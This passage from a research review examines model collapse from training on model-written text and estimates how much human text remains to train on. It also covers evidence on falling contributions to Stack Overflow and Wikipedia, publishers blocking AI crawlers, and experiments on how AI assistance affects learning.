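If copying is perfect, the share of fresh text at this point is $u(1-c)/[c(1-u)]$, or about 12% if 5% of facts change per generation. If copying fidelity is 0.9, the share has to be 29%, because people must also replace what the copies lose. If text that models publish directly makes up half of the training data, twice as many people have to find things out for themselves to keep the fresh share the same.

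A better training method would not raise the model's accuracy in the long run, because people would respond by asking it more and learning less. Making it harder to find things out would lower accuracy. If the difficulty rose to 0.5, for instance because useful websites had closed, accuracy would settle at 50%.

In Le's model, shared knowledge never collapses completely, as it can in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that learners gain less from effort as general knowledge shrinks, so a decline can feed itself. Le assumes that learners can always find the truth with the same effort, and they have more reason to do so when the AI gets worse. Which model is more realistic probably depends on the subject. Anyone can look up a train timetable, but diagnosing a patient takes knowledge passed on by other people.

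Two changes to the model let people do better than Rogers' paradox allows. The first varies the cost of finding out evenly across people, from 0 to 0.6. People with low costs then keep learning, accuracy settles at 81% when language models write 30% of the text, and the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.84. The gain goes to people with high costs. The second change lets users check an answer at a cost of 0.05 and find out for themselves when it is wrong. Accuracy and average payoff then both settle at about 0.93, and what the checkers write is correct. This works as long as checking costs less than $c(1-c)$, which is 0.21 here.

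Le has tested the equilibrium only in simulation. It requires people to notice how often the AI is wrong. If they overestimate its accuracy, they will keep asking it questions after its accuracy has dropped below $1-c$. Le also assumes that the AI gets all its new facts from what people write. In practice, developers can pay experts, and AI systems can sometimes check a result themselves, for example by running code. Such sources would reduce the number of people who have to find things out, but in Le's model they would raise the final accuracy only if they could keep it above $1-c$ with nobody else learning.

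### Filtered training at the frontier

Large developers filter their data, but most of these experiments use unfiltered text. Kazdan and colleagues consider their own results pessimistic for this reason. But a filter that selects typical text can increase the loss of rare words. When Le kept the half of OPT-125m's output that the model rated most likely, only 5% of rare words survived ten generations, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. In the trigram model, a filter that favoured rare words preserved more of them, but it also preserved the errors around them, and perplexity rose more than it did without a filter.

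Le did not test filters that check text against something outside the model, such as a proof checker, and these need not favor typical text. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows in theory that error grows exponentially without enough real data, and proposes that models verify their own output. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) proves that data cleaning, output filtering and watermarking (hidden marks that identify model-written text) work in some settings and fail in others.

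Frontier models show no sign of general collapse. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. Their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text from its earlier models, so training on model-written text is compatible with rapid progress.

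Average loss is a poor test for early collapse, though, because common content dominates the average. In Le's experiment with research abstracts, the damage per rare word was more than twice the damage per frequent word. OpenAI also measured loss on its own computer code, so its results are little evidence about obscure history or minority languages. And more computing power or better methods could outweigh any harm from synthetic data. To isolate that harm, a developer would have to train the same model with and without synthetic data. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues pretrained models with different proportions of synthetic data and found that models trained with higher proportions performed worse. Their result is limited to the synthetic text they used, and developers can produce better text.

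The small experiments show how copying loses knowledge, and this mechanism does not depend on a model's size, but their percentages do not apply to frontier models. In Le's Darwin experiment, 10% fresh text was 3,000 words, which would almost certainly not include a word that occurs once in a million. In a corpus of 10 trillion words, 10% would contain that word about a million times. The content at risk in frontier training is therefore much rarer, such as facts that only a handful of pages mention or that are so new that few people have written about them yet. Developers could look for such losses by separately reporting each model generation's accuracy on little-known and recently changed facts.

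## Estimates of how much human text is left to train on

Developers could soon be training on all the public text that people have already written, even if people write more every year, because training sets have grown much faster than the web. People often merge this claim with a separate one, that people will write less in future.

Text stays available after a developer has trained on it, so running out means only that developers can't make the next training set bigger by adding more public text. Bigger training sets have been one of the main sources of progress in AI.

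### Epoch AI's inventory

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Nobody can count the web directly, so Villalobos and colleagues used Google's index as a measure of the public web. They estimated its size at 250 billion pages, with a plausible range of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. An average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Multiplying these central figures gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The researchers instead combined the full range of each figure and got a median of 510 trillion.

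Villalobos and colleagues adjusted this total for quality and repetition. Much of the text on the web makes models worse or adds nothing, and filtering experiments suggested that developers could keep 10% to 40% of the text left after removing duplicates. Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Earlier experiments implied that repetition could have the same effect as having at most 3 to 15 times as much data, but Villalobos and colleagues capped this multiplier at 5 because the highest values would waste too much computing power. For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and counting it three times gives about 300 trillion.

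They then compared the stock with demand. The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2010. One projection extended this growth, and a second used the expected growth in computing power. They averaged the two and expected a single training run to use the whole stock in 2028, with an 80% chance that this would happen between 2026 and 2032.

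Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues were much more pessimistic in their earlier forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022). They expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026, most likely in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Even so, they estimated only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of AI models by 2040.

The 2022 estimate of about 10 trillion tokens was based on the assumption that high-quality text was an even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that repeating text during training does little harm raised it by another factor of two to five. The estimate grew thirtyfold in two years because developers had learned to use more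 of the existing text. It could rise again for the same reason, or fall if more website owners block crawlers.

### A simple projection

Suppose the largest training set has $D$ tokens, grows by a factor $g$ each year and draws on a fixed stock of $S$ tokens. It catches up with the stock after

$$T=\frac{\ln(S/D)}{\ln g}$$

years. With 10 trillion tokens in 2024, a stock of 100 trillion and growth of 2.4, that takes 2.6 years.

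Training on the same text more than once postpones the date when developers run out of human text to train on, but a model learns less from each additional pass. If, hypothetically, each pass were worth 80% of the one before, four passes would be worth 2.95 times as much as one, and even an unlimited number would be worth only five times as much.

| Passes through the text | Equivalent in new text (trillion tokens) | Years until used up, growth of 2.4 | Years until used up, growth of 1.5 |
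|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 295 | 3.9 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 446 | 4.3 | 9.4 |
| Unlimited | 500 | 4.5 | 9.6 |

If training sets keep growing at the historical rate, training on the same text repeatedly makes the supply last less than two years longer. Ten passes over the text take ten times the computing power of one pass but are only 4.5 times as useful. Slower growth in training sets extends the supply by more than repetition does.

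New writing hardly affects when developers will run out of existing text. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the web's text grows by between 0% and 10% a year, and growth of 10% would postpone the date in the first row by less than four months. Evidence that people are writing more or less is therefore almost no help in predicting that date. It matters afterwards, because once developers have used all the existing text, new writing is the only source of additional public human text.

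### Where training sets stand in 2026

Nobody outside the leading companies can say whether their training datasets have reached the size of the available stock of human text. OpenAI's disclosure for GPT-6 Astra gives only "more than 10 trillion tokens", a level that Meta's Llama 3 had already passed in 2024 with 15 trillion. Developers of open models publish more, but they rarely describe what their text consists of. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents for 41 open models or groups of models. Developers gave the size of the training data for 37 of them, but adequately described the mix of subject areas for only three and the mix of languages for only two. Later releases were often less informative than earlier ones.

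The computing power used to train a model gives a rough estimate of how much text it needs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that computing power for training frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Getting the best model from a given amount of computing power takes about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Under that rule, the amount of text needed grows with the square root of computing power, or about 2.2-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that models of GPT-4's generation would have needed about 13 trillion tokens. Two more years of growth would bring this to 65 trillion, well below the estimated stock of human text.

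But many developers overtrain, meaning they train a smaller model on more text so that it costs less to run. With five times as many tokens per parameter, a model trained with the same computing power would use about 145 trillion tokens, and with a hundred times as many, 650 trillion. The central estimate of the stock of human text lies between these two figures.

Patel and Han write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) that developers overtrain frontier models by up to a factor of 100, and they refer to pretraining on hundreds of trillions of tokens. If they are right, the largest developers may already have used the whole stock of human text. That would fit the 2024 forecast, in which overtraining by a factor of 100 brought the date when the stock runs out forward to 2025. But a training run of that size could also include a lot of synthetic and repeated text.

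### What developers can use instead

Synthetic data is plentiful. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. The hard part is choosing what to keep, because models repeatedly trained on unchecked output lose rare content and accumulate errors. If 30% of a model's solutions to a set of problems are right, a checker that accepts every right solution and 5% of the wrong ones leaves a data set that is 90% right. If it accepts half of the wrong ones, the data set is only 46% right. A proof checker is ideal because it accepts no invalid proofs, but few subjects have anything like it.

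Developers also use checkers in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each result, for example by running code or comparing a number with the known answer. Training then makes the steps that led to right answers more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution, but the model has to succeed occasionally. If it solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 64 attempts give it a 47% chance of at least one success to learn from. If it succeeds in 0.01% of attempts, the chance is 0.6%. Pretraining on text makes the first successes likely. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge and later training lets it use that knowledge.

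This method still needs skilled people, but fewer per token. They have to choose problems worth solving and write tests that wrong answers fail. If a programmer forgets to test for an empty file, the model can learn to write code that crashes on one.

Records of AI use are another source of training data. When a programmer pastes in an error message, rejects the first fix and accepts the second, the record is valuable because she could tell which fix worked. If a user accepts a wrong answer, the model's mistake enters the data with the user's apparent approval. These records therefore become less useful if users lose their skills or never acquire them.

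Private messages and social media posts contain more text than the public web, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that training on them would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. They also call such training a grave violation of privacy and doubt that one developer could obtain all the text, since competing companies hold it.

Paying people to write cannot replace the web. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The existing market is much smaller. Mercor's experts received roughly $410 million in the first half of 2026. If they earned an average of $100 an hour and typed the whole time, they would have written about 10 billion words, or roughly 0.1% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens. Developers pay these rates for difficult examples and reliable grading,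 which depend more directly on human skill than the other substitutes do.

### Pretraining results in 2026

OpenAI's models have been improving faster at predicting unseen text, whereas one would expect progress to slow if a shortage of text were already holding back pretraining. In the data that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the loss of OpenAI's models (measured as log-perplexity) fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Perplexity itself went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14%. The size of the acceleration depends on how the trend is fitted, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, gives METR's range as four to ten times. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less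 clearly.

These results refute the prediction that pretraining would stall by the middle of the decade. They are weaker evidence about how much human text is left, because OpenAI did not publish what each model trained on. More text, better filtering, synthetic data, better methods and more computing power could each have contributed. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simpler explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the supply of text had little to do with either the slowdown or the later gains. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the test set was small and that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have affected the comparison.

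Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. Most of that progress must have come from training after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among open models that reason before answering, capability at a given perplexity rises about half as fast as capability at the open frontier, but is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models. Developers can therefore make considerable progress without their models getting better at predicting text.

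Patel and Han's experiments are a reason to take the shortage seriously. They trained small models on combinations of data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Data quality may matter less for large models, which can learn from mediocre text without running out of capacity. Stricter filtering also leaves less data, and training on a small, excellent set dozens of times works worse than training on a larger set of lower average quality. If most past gains in pretraining came from better data, future gains may depend on synthetic data, which Patel and Han did not test.

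### Mathematics and other fields

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. No human-written text contained this proof, so the stock of human mathematics does not limit what AI can find. The proof is also a counterexample to the assumption in Acemoglu and colleagues' basic model that AI adds nothing to general knowledge.

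People still contributed. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, and someone who understands the hypothesis has to confirm that the formal statement expresses it correctly, since Lean checks only that the proof follows. Prediction from text also seems to matter in mathematics. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its groundbreaking mathematical results began with a model whose log-perplexity was about 0.76, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4.

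Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof without outside information, and a checked proof stays true. Software shares some of this advantage because a developer can run a program thousands of times, but progress there has still been uneven. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on WeirdML V2, a test that allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Its researchers suggest that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

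Facts that change pose a different problem, because a model can't work out by reasoning which company bought another last week or what a regulator has just banned. A program can check a model's answer only if somebody has recorded the right one, so developers need a steady supply of new reports. AI systems can collect some new facts from sensors, transaction records or laboratory experiments, but they still depend on people for testimony, such as what a witness saw or how a patient feels.

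In other fields, answers can be checked only years later or not at all. If a treatment's effects take five years to appear, advice given in 2026 can't be checked against them until 2031, when doctors may be using other drugs. No test can establish whether a history is fair or a contract clause is prudent. A developer can ask experts to grade such answers, or train another model to imitate their grades, but any mistakes the graders miss will be counted as correct answers. In the earlier example, a grader who accepted half of the wrong solutions left a data set that was mostly wrong, and producing more solutions would have made it larger but no more accurate.

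## What website records show about public writing

Without people, AI developers would struggle to obtain facts that change, so it matters whether people still add those facts to public websites. Stack Overflow and Wikipedia keep unusually good records. Stack Overflow lets anyone search a database of its posts, and Wikipedia publishes data on how readers reach each article. Stack Overflow now receives only a tiny fraction of the new questions it received before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while Wikipedia has lost a small share of its readers since then.

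### The first six months after ChatGPT

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites to estimate how much of its decline ChatGPT caused. Two of them, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese programming site Segmentfault, were chosen because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two cover university and research mathematics, which early versions of ChatGPT handled poorly. The data are weekly counts of questions and answers from January 2022 to May 2023.

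The five sites followed similar trends until ChatGPT appeared. Over the next six months, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to the other sites, and the gap had reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. Kallel and El Louadi describe the 25% as a fall in questions, but it covers both questions and answers. Questions alone fell by an average of 10%, but this estimate is so uncertain that they may not have fallen at all.

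The 25% estimate could be too low, since some Russian and Chinese programmers got around the restrictions on ChatGPT and may have posted less on their countries' sites too. A 2023 survey of 89,000 programmers gives weak evidence that ChatGPT reduces posting. ChatGPT users were 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute to Stack Overflow every week than similar programmers who did not use it. But Stack Overflow recruited many of the respondents through its own site, so the survey probably missed people who had already left.

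Posts by first-time posters fell by only 8%, while posts by users who had posted between 1 and 100 times fell by 22% and posts by those who had posted more often fell by 15%. Experienced users mainly cut back on answers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering brought less recognition once fewer people used the site. If so, the personal reward that Gans's model of volunteers treats as constant had started to fall. Burtch and colleagues used a different method and found a sharp drop among newcomers, which makes the 8% figure less encouraging.

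### Question counts up to October 2026

The comparison stops in May 2023 because good AI models then became available in Russia and China and got better at mathematics. Nobody has an equally good estimate of AI's effect on the much larger decline that followed. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives Stack Overflow's question totals from the site's database.

| Year | New questions | Change from previous year |
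|---|---|---|
| 2016 (highest year) | 2,183,926 | |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 | |

Stack Overflow had 969 new questions in September 2026, down from a peak of 207,169 in March 2014, according to Cornelißen's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). October was on course for about 1,000. Counts for individual months in 2026 depend on the search date. For June, PPC Land found 1,076 questions and Cornelißen found 1,705. The database also leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete the old ones, so the true decline is probably steeper.

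The number of questions on Stack Overflow had already fallen by almost half between its 2014 peak and ChatGPT's release. Many programmers blame strict moderation. PPC Land cites research that found 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, adds that moderators went on strike in 2023 and that the site changed its policy on AI-written content, so AI cannot explain the whole decline since 2022.

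These older problems probably explain only a small part of the drop, though. Questions fell by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022, faster than earlier in the site's decline. If they had kept falling at that rate, people would still have asked roughly 58,000 questions in September 2026.

The percentage decline got larger each year through 2025. This could have happened because the site became less useful as people left, or because programmers gradually switched to better AI tools. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025.

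Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by checking whether equally difficult questions now wait longer for a good answer. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, the number of answers fell by 22% and the number of questions with an accepted answer fell by 26%. This is at most a weak sign that answers got worse, because people had less time to accept answers to the newer questions.

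### Which questions disappeared

It would do little harm if people stopped asking questions that the site had already answered many times. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions about Python programming by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%.

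Han and colleagues' conclusion that complex knowledge "persists" is true only of its share of Stack Overflow questions. If the same percentages applied to the whole site, advanced questions fell from roughly 16,000 a month in November 2022 to about 2,000 in late 2025, while basic questions fell from around 36,000 to fewer than 300. Gans's model correctly predicts a shift towards harder material, but in the model volunteers also answer hard questions that they would previously have left to others. On Stack Overflow, people are asking far fewer hard questions.

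The share of easy questions fell mainly on subjects that people had already discussed at length. Similarly, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts about widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript fell the most. Models had the most training data on these subjects, and one more question about them was least likely to add anything. However, popular languages change, and a question about the latest version can be new even if the site has a million older ones.

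The share of questions with more negative than positive votes hardly changed in the first six months after ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT did not displace only bad questions. Questions later became harder, and the code in them became more complex. The increase in difficulty may therefore come partly from people asking about complicated code that an AI wrote for them.

### Wikipedia's readers and editors

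The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported an 8% fall in human page views over a year. Vincent and Pham (2026) note in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI* that the foundation had recently become better at detecting bots that pose as people. Total visits rose because crawler visits increased by more than human visits fell. The 8% figure alone does not show why people visited less.

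*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) isolated one possible cause. In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, AI-written answers above the usual links, to all users in the United States, but it did not show them by default in Germany or France until 2025. The study therefore compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German or French versions.

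English articles in the German comparison averaged 4,222 search-engine visits a month each before the launch and 3,559 afterwards, a fall of 15.7%. Search visits to the German versions also fell, by 10.8%, so the English articles had about 5.5% fewer than if their visits had fallen at the German rate. Relative to the French versions, the loss was 4.8%. These relative losses exclude any readers whom all the editions lost to chatbots.

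Peyronnet quotes a higher estimate, a loss of about 15% of daily traffic to exposed articles. The lower figures come from the October 2026 version of Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's paper and cover all the English articles in the sample, including those for which Google showed no AI Overview. If the whole loss came from Americans, who make up about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic, their search visits fell by about 13%. But Google also launched AI Overviews in other countries during 2024, so the loss among Americans was probably smaller.

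Their estimate is valid only if the language editions would have followed similar trends had Google changed nothing. It is no longer statistically significant if the editions could have drifted apart by more than about 40% of the largest shift before the launch. A comparison with Japanese articles gives a loss of 16.5%, although Japanese readers are less similar to English ones and the comparison covers a shorter period. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the total loss at about 100 million visits a month. That is only about 1% of Wikipedia's page views in all languages, but it excludes any further articles those visitors would have opened.

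The effect on a single search can be much larger. PPC Land describes a randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 39.8% when they appeared. Users did not rate their experience any higher with them, which is evidence against Peyronnet's assumption that people prefer direct answers to links. Zhang and colleagues found that Reddit discussions gained comments and commenters after Google introduced AI Overviews. The overviews often link to Reddit, so they can also bring contributors to a site.

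The evidence on Wikipedia's editors is weaker than the evidence on its readers. Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied popular, recently created articles. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, the study found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost more readers than other articles after ChatGPT's release, but it found weaker evidence that people also edited them less.

A small number of people write most of Wikipedia, so editing may not fall as much as readership. The greater risk is that fewer readers make a first edit, which would leave the site short of experienced editors years later. Page views don't measure first edits, but researchers could count them on the same English, German and French articles before and after May 2024.

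Crawlers also cost Wikimedia money. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* recounts Wikimedia's April 2025 statement that crawlers caused 65% of its most expensive traffic and made it harder to serve human readers at busy times. Crawling does resemble fishing in that a crawler uses server capacity that a reader may need at that moment.

### Publishers that block AI crawlers

A website can use a text file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore the request. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined these files in August and September 2025. Among the million most popular websites, 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 25.2% of the top thousand. More than 14% of news and entertainment sites blocked it, but only 4% of shopping sites did, as they lose less if an AI repeats their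 content.

Sites with more reliable content are more likely to block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 61.3% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file named at least one AI crawler, compared with 12.3% of misinformation sites. Nearly all the sites that named a crawler told it not to visit any page. This fits Peyronnet's prediction that the best publishers leave first. The overall rate of 10.6% is close to the share of publishers blocking crawlers at the extinction threshold in Peyronnet's example, but this is a coincidence because the example's parameters are invented.

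Large publishers lost traffic when they blocked AI crawlers, according to research by Zhao and Berman (2025) that Peyronnet cites. Sites may therefore hesitate to block crawlers even if they object to the copying. Sites also distinguish between crawlers. Only 6.0% of the top million blocked Perplexity's crawler, which serves an AI search engine that can send visitors back. Some news organisations block every popular AI crawler except that of a company that has paid for a licence.

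Fan and colleagues (2025) found that respecting publishers' opt-outs did not reduce AI models' general knowledge, but it did reduce their knowledge of specialised fields when the major publishers in those fields opted out. A well-known fact appears on thousands of pages, so a model can learn it from sites that remain open, but a detail about a rare disease may appear in only a few journals.

Blocking rates measure crawlers' access to websites, not how much people write. Evidence that people are writing less would have to come from a decline in new material on the blocked sites.

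### More text with uncertain authorship

Counts of new posts and pages can also overstate how much new writing people produce, because AI may have written some of them. Stack Overflow banned AI-written posts within a week of ChatGPT's release, but Han and colleagues note that the site enforced the ban imperfectly, so AI may have written some of the few remaining questions.

*Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* cites research showing that Wikipedia contains more AI-generated text than it used to. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI has written or edited text on about a quarter of pages on the crawlable web. A new page used to be a rough sign that somebody had spent time on it, but that is no longer a safe assumption.

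AI-written text also takes up the time of the people who check it. An article with invented sources can look as careful as a good one, so an editor has to look up each source to tell them apart. Wikipedia editions in small languages are especially vulnerable because they have few volunteers to do this. A site could therefore gain pages while losing reliable information.

### Whether contributions have moved or vanished

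Vincent and Pham argue that much of the missing public writing has moved into the private records of AI companies. A programmer who once posted a question about a bug now gives the problem to a coding agent, which tries several fixes and runs the program after each one. The company that runs the agent receives a record of the session, which can contain more detail than a forum post. OpenAI's disclosure for GPT-6 Astra lists users' conversations among its training data.

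Vincent and Pham use the term "quasi-enclosure" for when a company collects what its users work out, trains a model on it and sells the result back to the public, for now at a low price. The public still benefits, but the company can raise the price or withdraw the model. They think total contributions may even have increased, since almost everyone who uses a coding agent produces useful data, while most visitors to Stack Overflow only read. This is plausible, but their main evidence is a general impression that people are building more software.

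The paradox of reuse, in which reusing a site's content reduces visits to that site, was a concern long before chatbots. By 2015, Google was already showing facts from Wikipedia above its search results, often without credit. Vincent and Pham describe crediting the source as a relatively simple fix in that case. But AI Overviews link to their sources and still reduced visits to Wikipedia.

Even if contributions have only moved to private AI conversations, the public can no longer check or reuse them. On Stack Overflow, other programmers could correct an answer or, in Cornelißen's example, warn that it no longer worked from version 3 of a program. Nobody else sees a private conversation, so five colleagues can ask an AI the same question and get five slightly different answers. A new AI company also cannot train on its rivals' conversation records, although it could train on Stack Overflow.

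In October 2026, Stack Overflow's head of community argued that critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge" (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey of 30,903 respondents, 64% said they visited less often for simple questions. The company sells access to its data, so it has an interest in presenting the archive as valuable. It is right that the archive's roughly 24 million questions still exist and that AI tools pass on their contents. But questions from the first seven months of 2026 added only about 0.05% to the archive, so it has almost stopped growing.

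We cannot tell from question counts whether contributions have moved or vanished, as Kallel and El Louadi also point out. Suppose people post 100 fewer questions because the archive already answered 70, users solved 20 with an AI's help, and users gave up or accepted a wrong answer on the other 10. The site's count would also fall by 100 with any other mix, but in this one only the 20 solutions moved into private records and only the last 10 cases are a real loss.

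AI companies could estimate this mix from their own records by sampling conversations about problems that appeared after the model's training data ended and checking how many led to a working fix. Independent researchers could instead follow consenting programmers as they adopt AI tools, and record what they post publicly, what they ask an AI and what they write down for colleagues. This would also show whether people had moved to other public places, such as the discussion pages of open-source projects.

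Outsiders could also test AI models on problems with old and new software. If programmers' solutions have moved into private records, models from AI companies with many users should do well on both, while models from companies that rely on the public web should fall behind mainly on the new software. If people no longer work out or record as many solutions, both groups of models should do worse on the new software. Models can learn a lot from manuals and source code, so the test would need problems that neither explains, such as a conflict between two companies' programs.

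## Controlled experiments on learning with AI

A programmer who uses a chatbot to fix a bug may not learn what caused it. In the models of shared knowledge and of workplace skill, AI reduces learning in roughly this way. Experiments testing this assumption have found effects ranging from large losses of learning to sizeable gains.

### Testing people without the tool

Researchers decide at random which students get the AI, so that the groups are alike on average at the start. If students chose for themselves, weaker students might use it more, and AI users would then score worse even if AI had no effect. Researchers then take the AI away and give everyone the same test, because a score earned with AI reflects both the student's ability and the tool's.

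Learners who perform much better with an AI tool can lose that advantage when they work without it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes a trial in which 69 learners aged 10 to 17 wrote programs over ten sessions. During training, those with an AI tool scored 1.67 standard deviations higher than those without it, which puts the average AI user ahead of about 95% of the other learners. On an unaided test straight afterwards, the AI users scored 61.3% and the others 62.9%.

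### Answers and hints in mathematics classes

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which involved nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that would give them answers. Others used a version that gave hints prepared by teachers and withheld the solution. A control group practised without AI.

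Practice scores were 48% higher with the open chatbot than in the control group, and 127% higher with the guided tutor. In the exam, which everyone took without AI, students who had used the open chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had used the guided tutor scored about the same as it. Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that a school judging by practice scores alone might have concluded that both tools had dramatically improved learning.

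The 17% loss is relative. Contractor and Reyes convert it to 0.19 standard deviations, which is about 5 percentage points below a control average of roughly 31%. The loss is moderate, but it came from a tool that had seemed to help.

The guided tutor prevented this loss but produced no detectable gain, even though its users solved more than twice as many practice problems. They probably learned less from each problem. For example, a student who solves twenty problems with a tutor and gains half a unit of skill from each learns as much as one who solves ten alone and gains one unit from each.

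### Software engineers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a trial for Anthropic with 52 software engineers. The engineers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none had used before. All could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

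The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to Anthropic. This gap of 17 percentage points is a relative loss of about a quarter, larger than the 17% loss in Bastani and colleagues' experiment. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference could be due to chance. Some participants in that group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

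The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical engineer in the control group made three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio handles operations that run at the same time. The quiz also tested this, so fixing those errors was preparation for it.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

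| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

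The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly better than the control group, and the other twelve averaged about 33%. The engineers chose their own style, and those who asked about concepts might have learned the most anyway, so these results don't establish that asking for explanations makes AI harmless.

### How much the style of use explains

An experiment on fractions shows how misleading such comparisons can be. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants a series of problems such as $(7/8-1/2)\times5/6$. The AI group had an assistant that already had the solutions, but lost access to it without warning before the last three problems.

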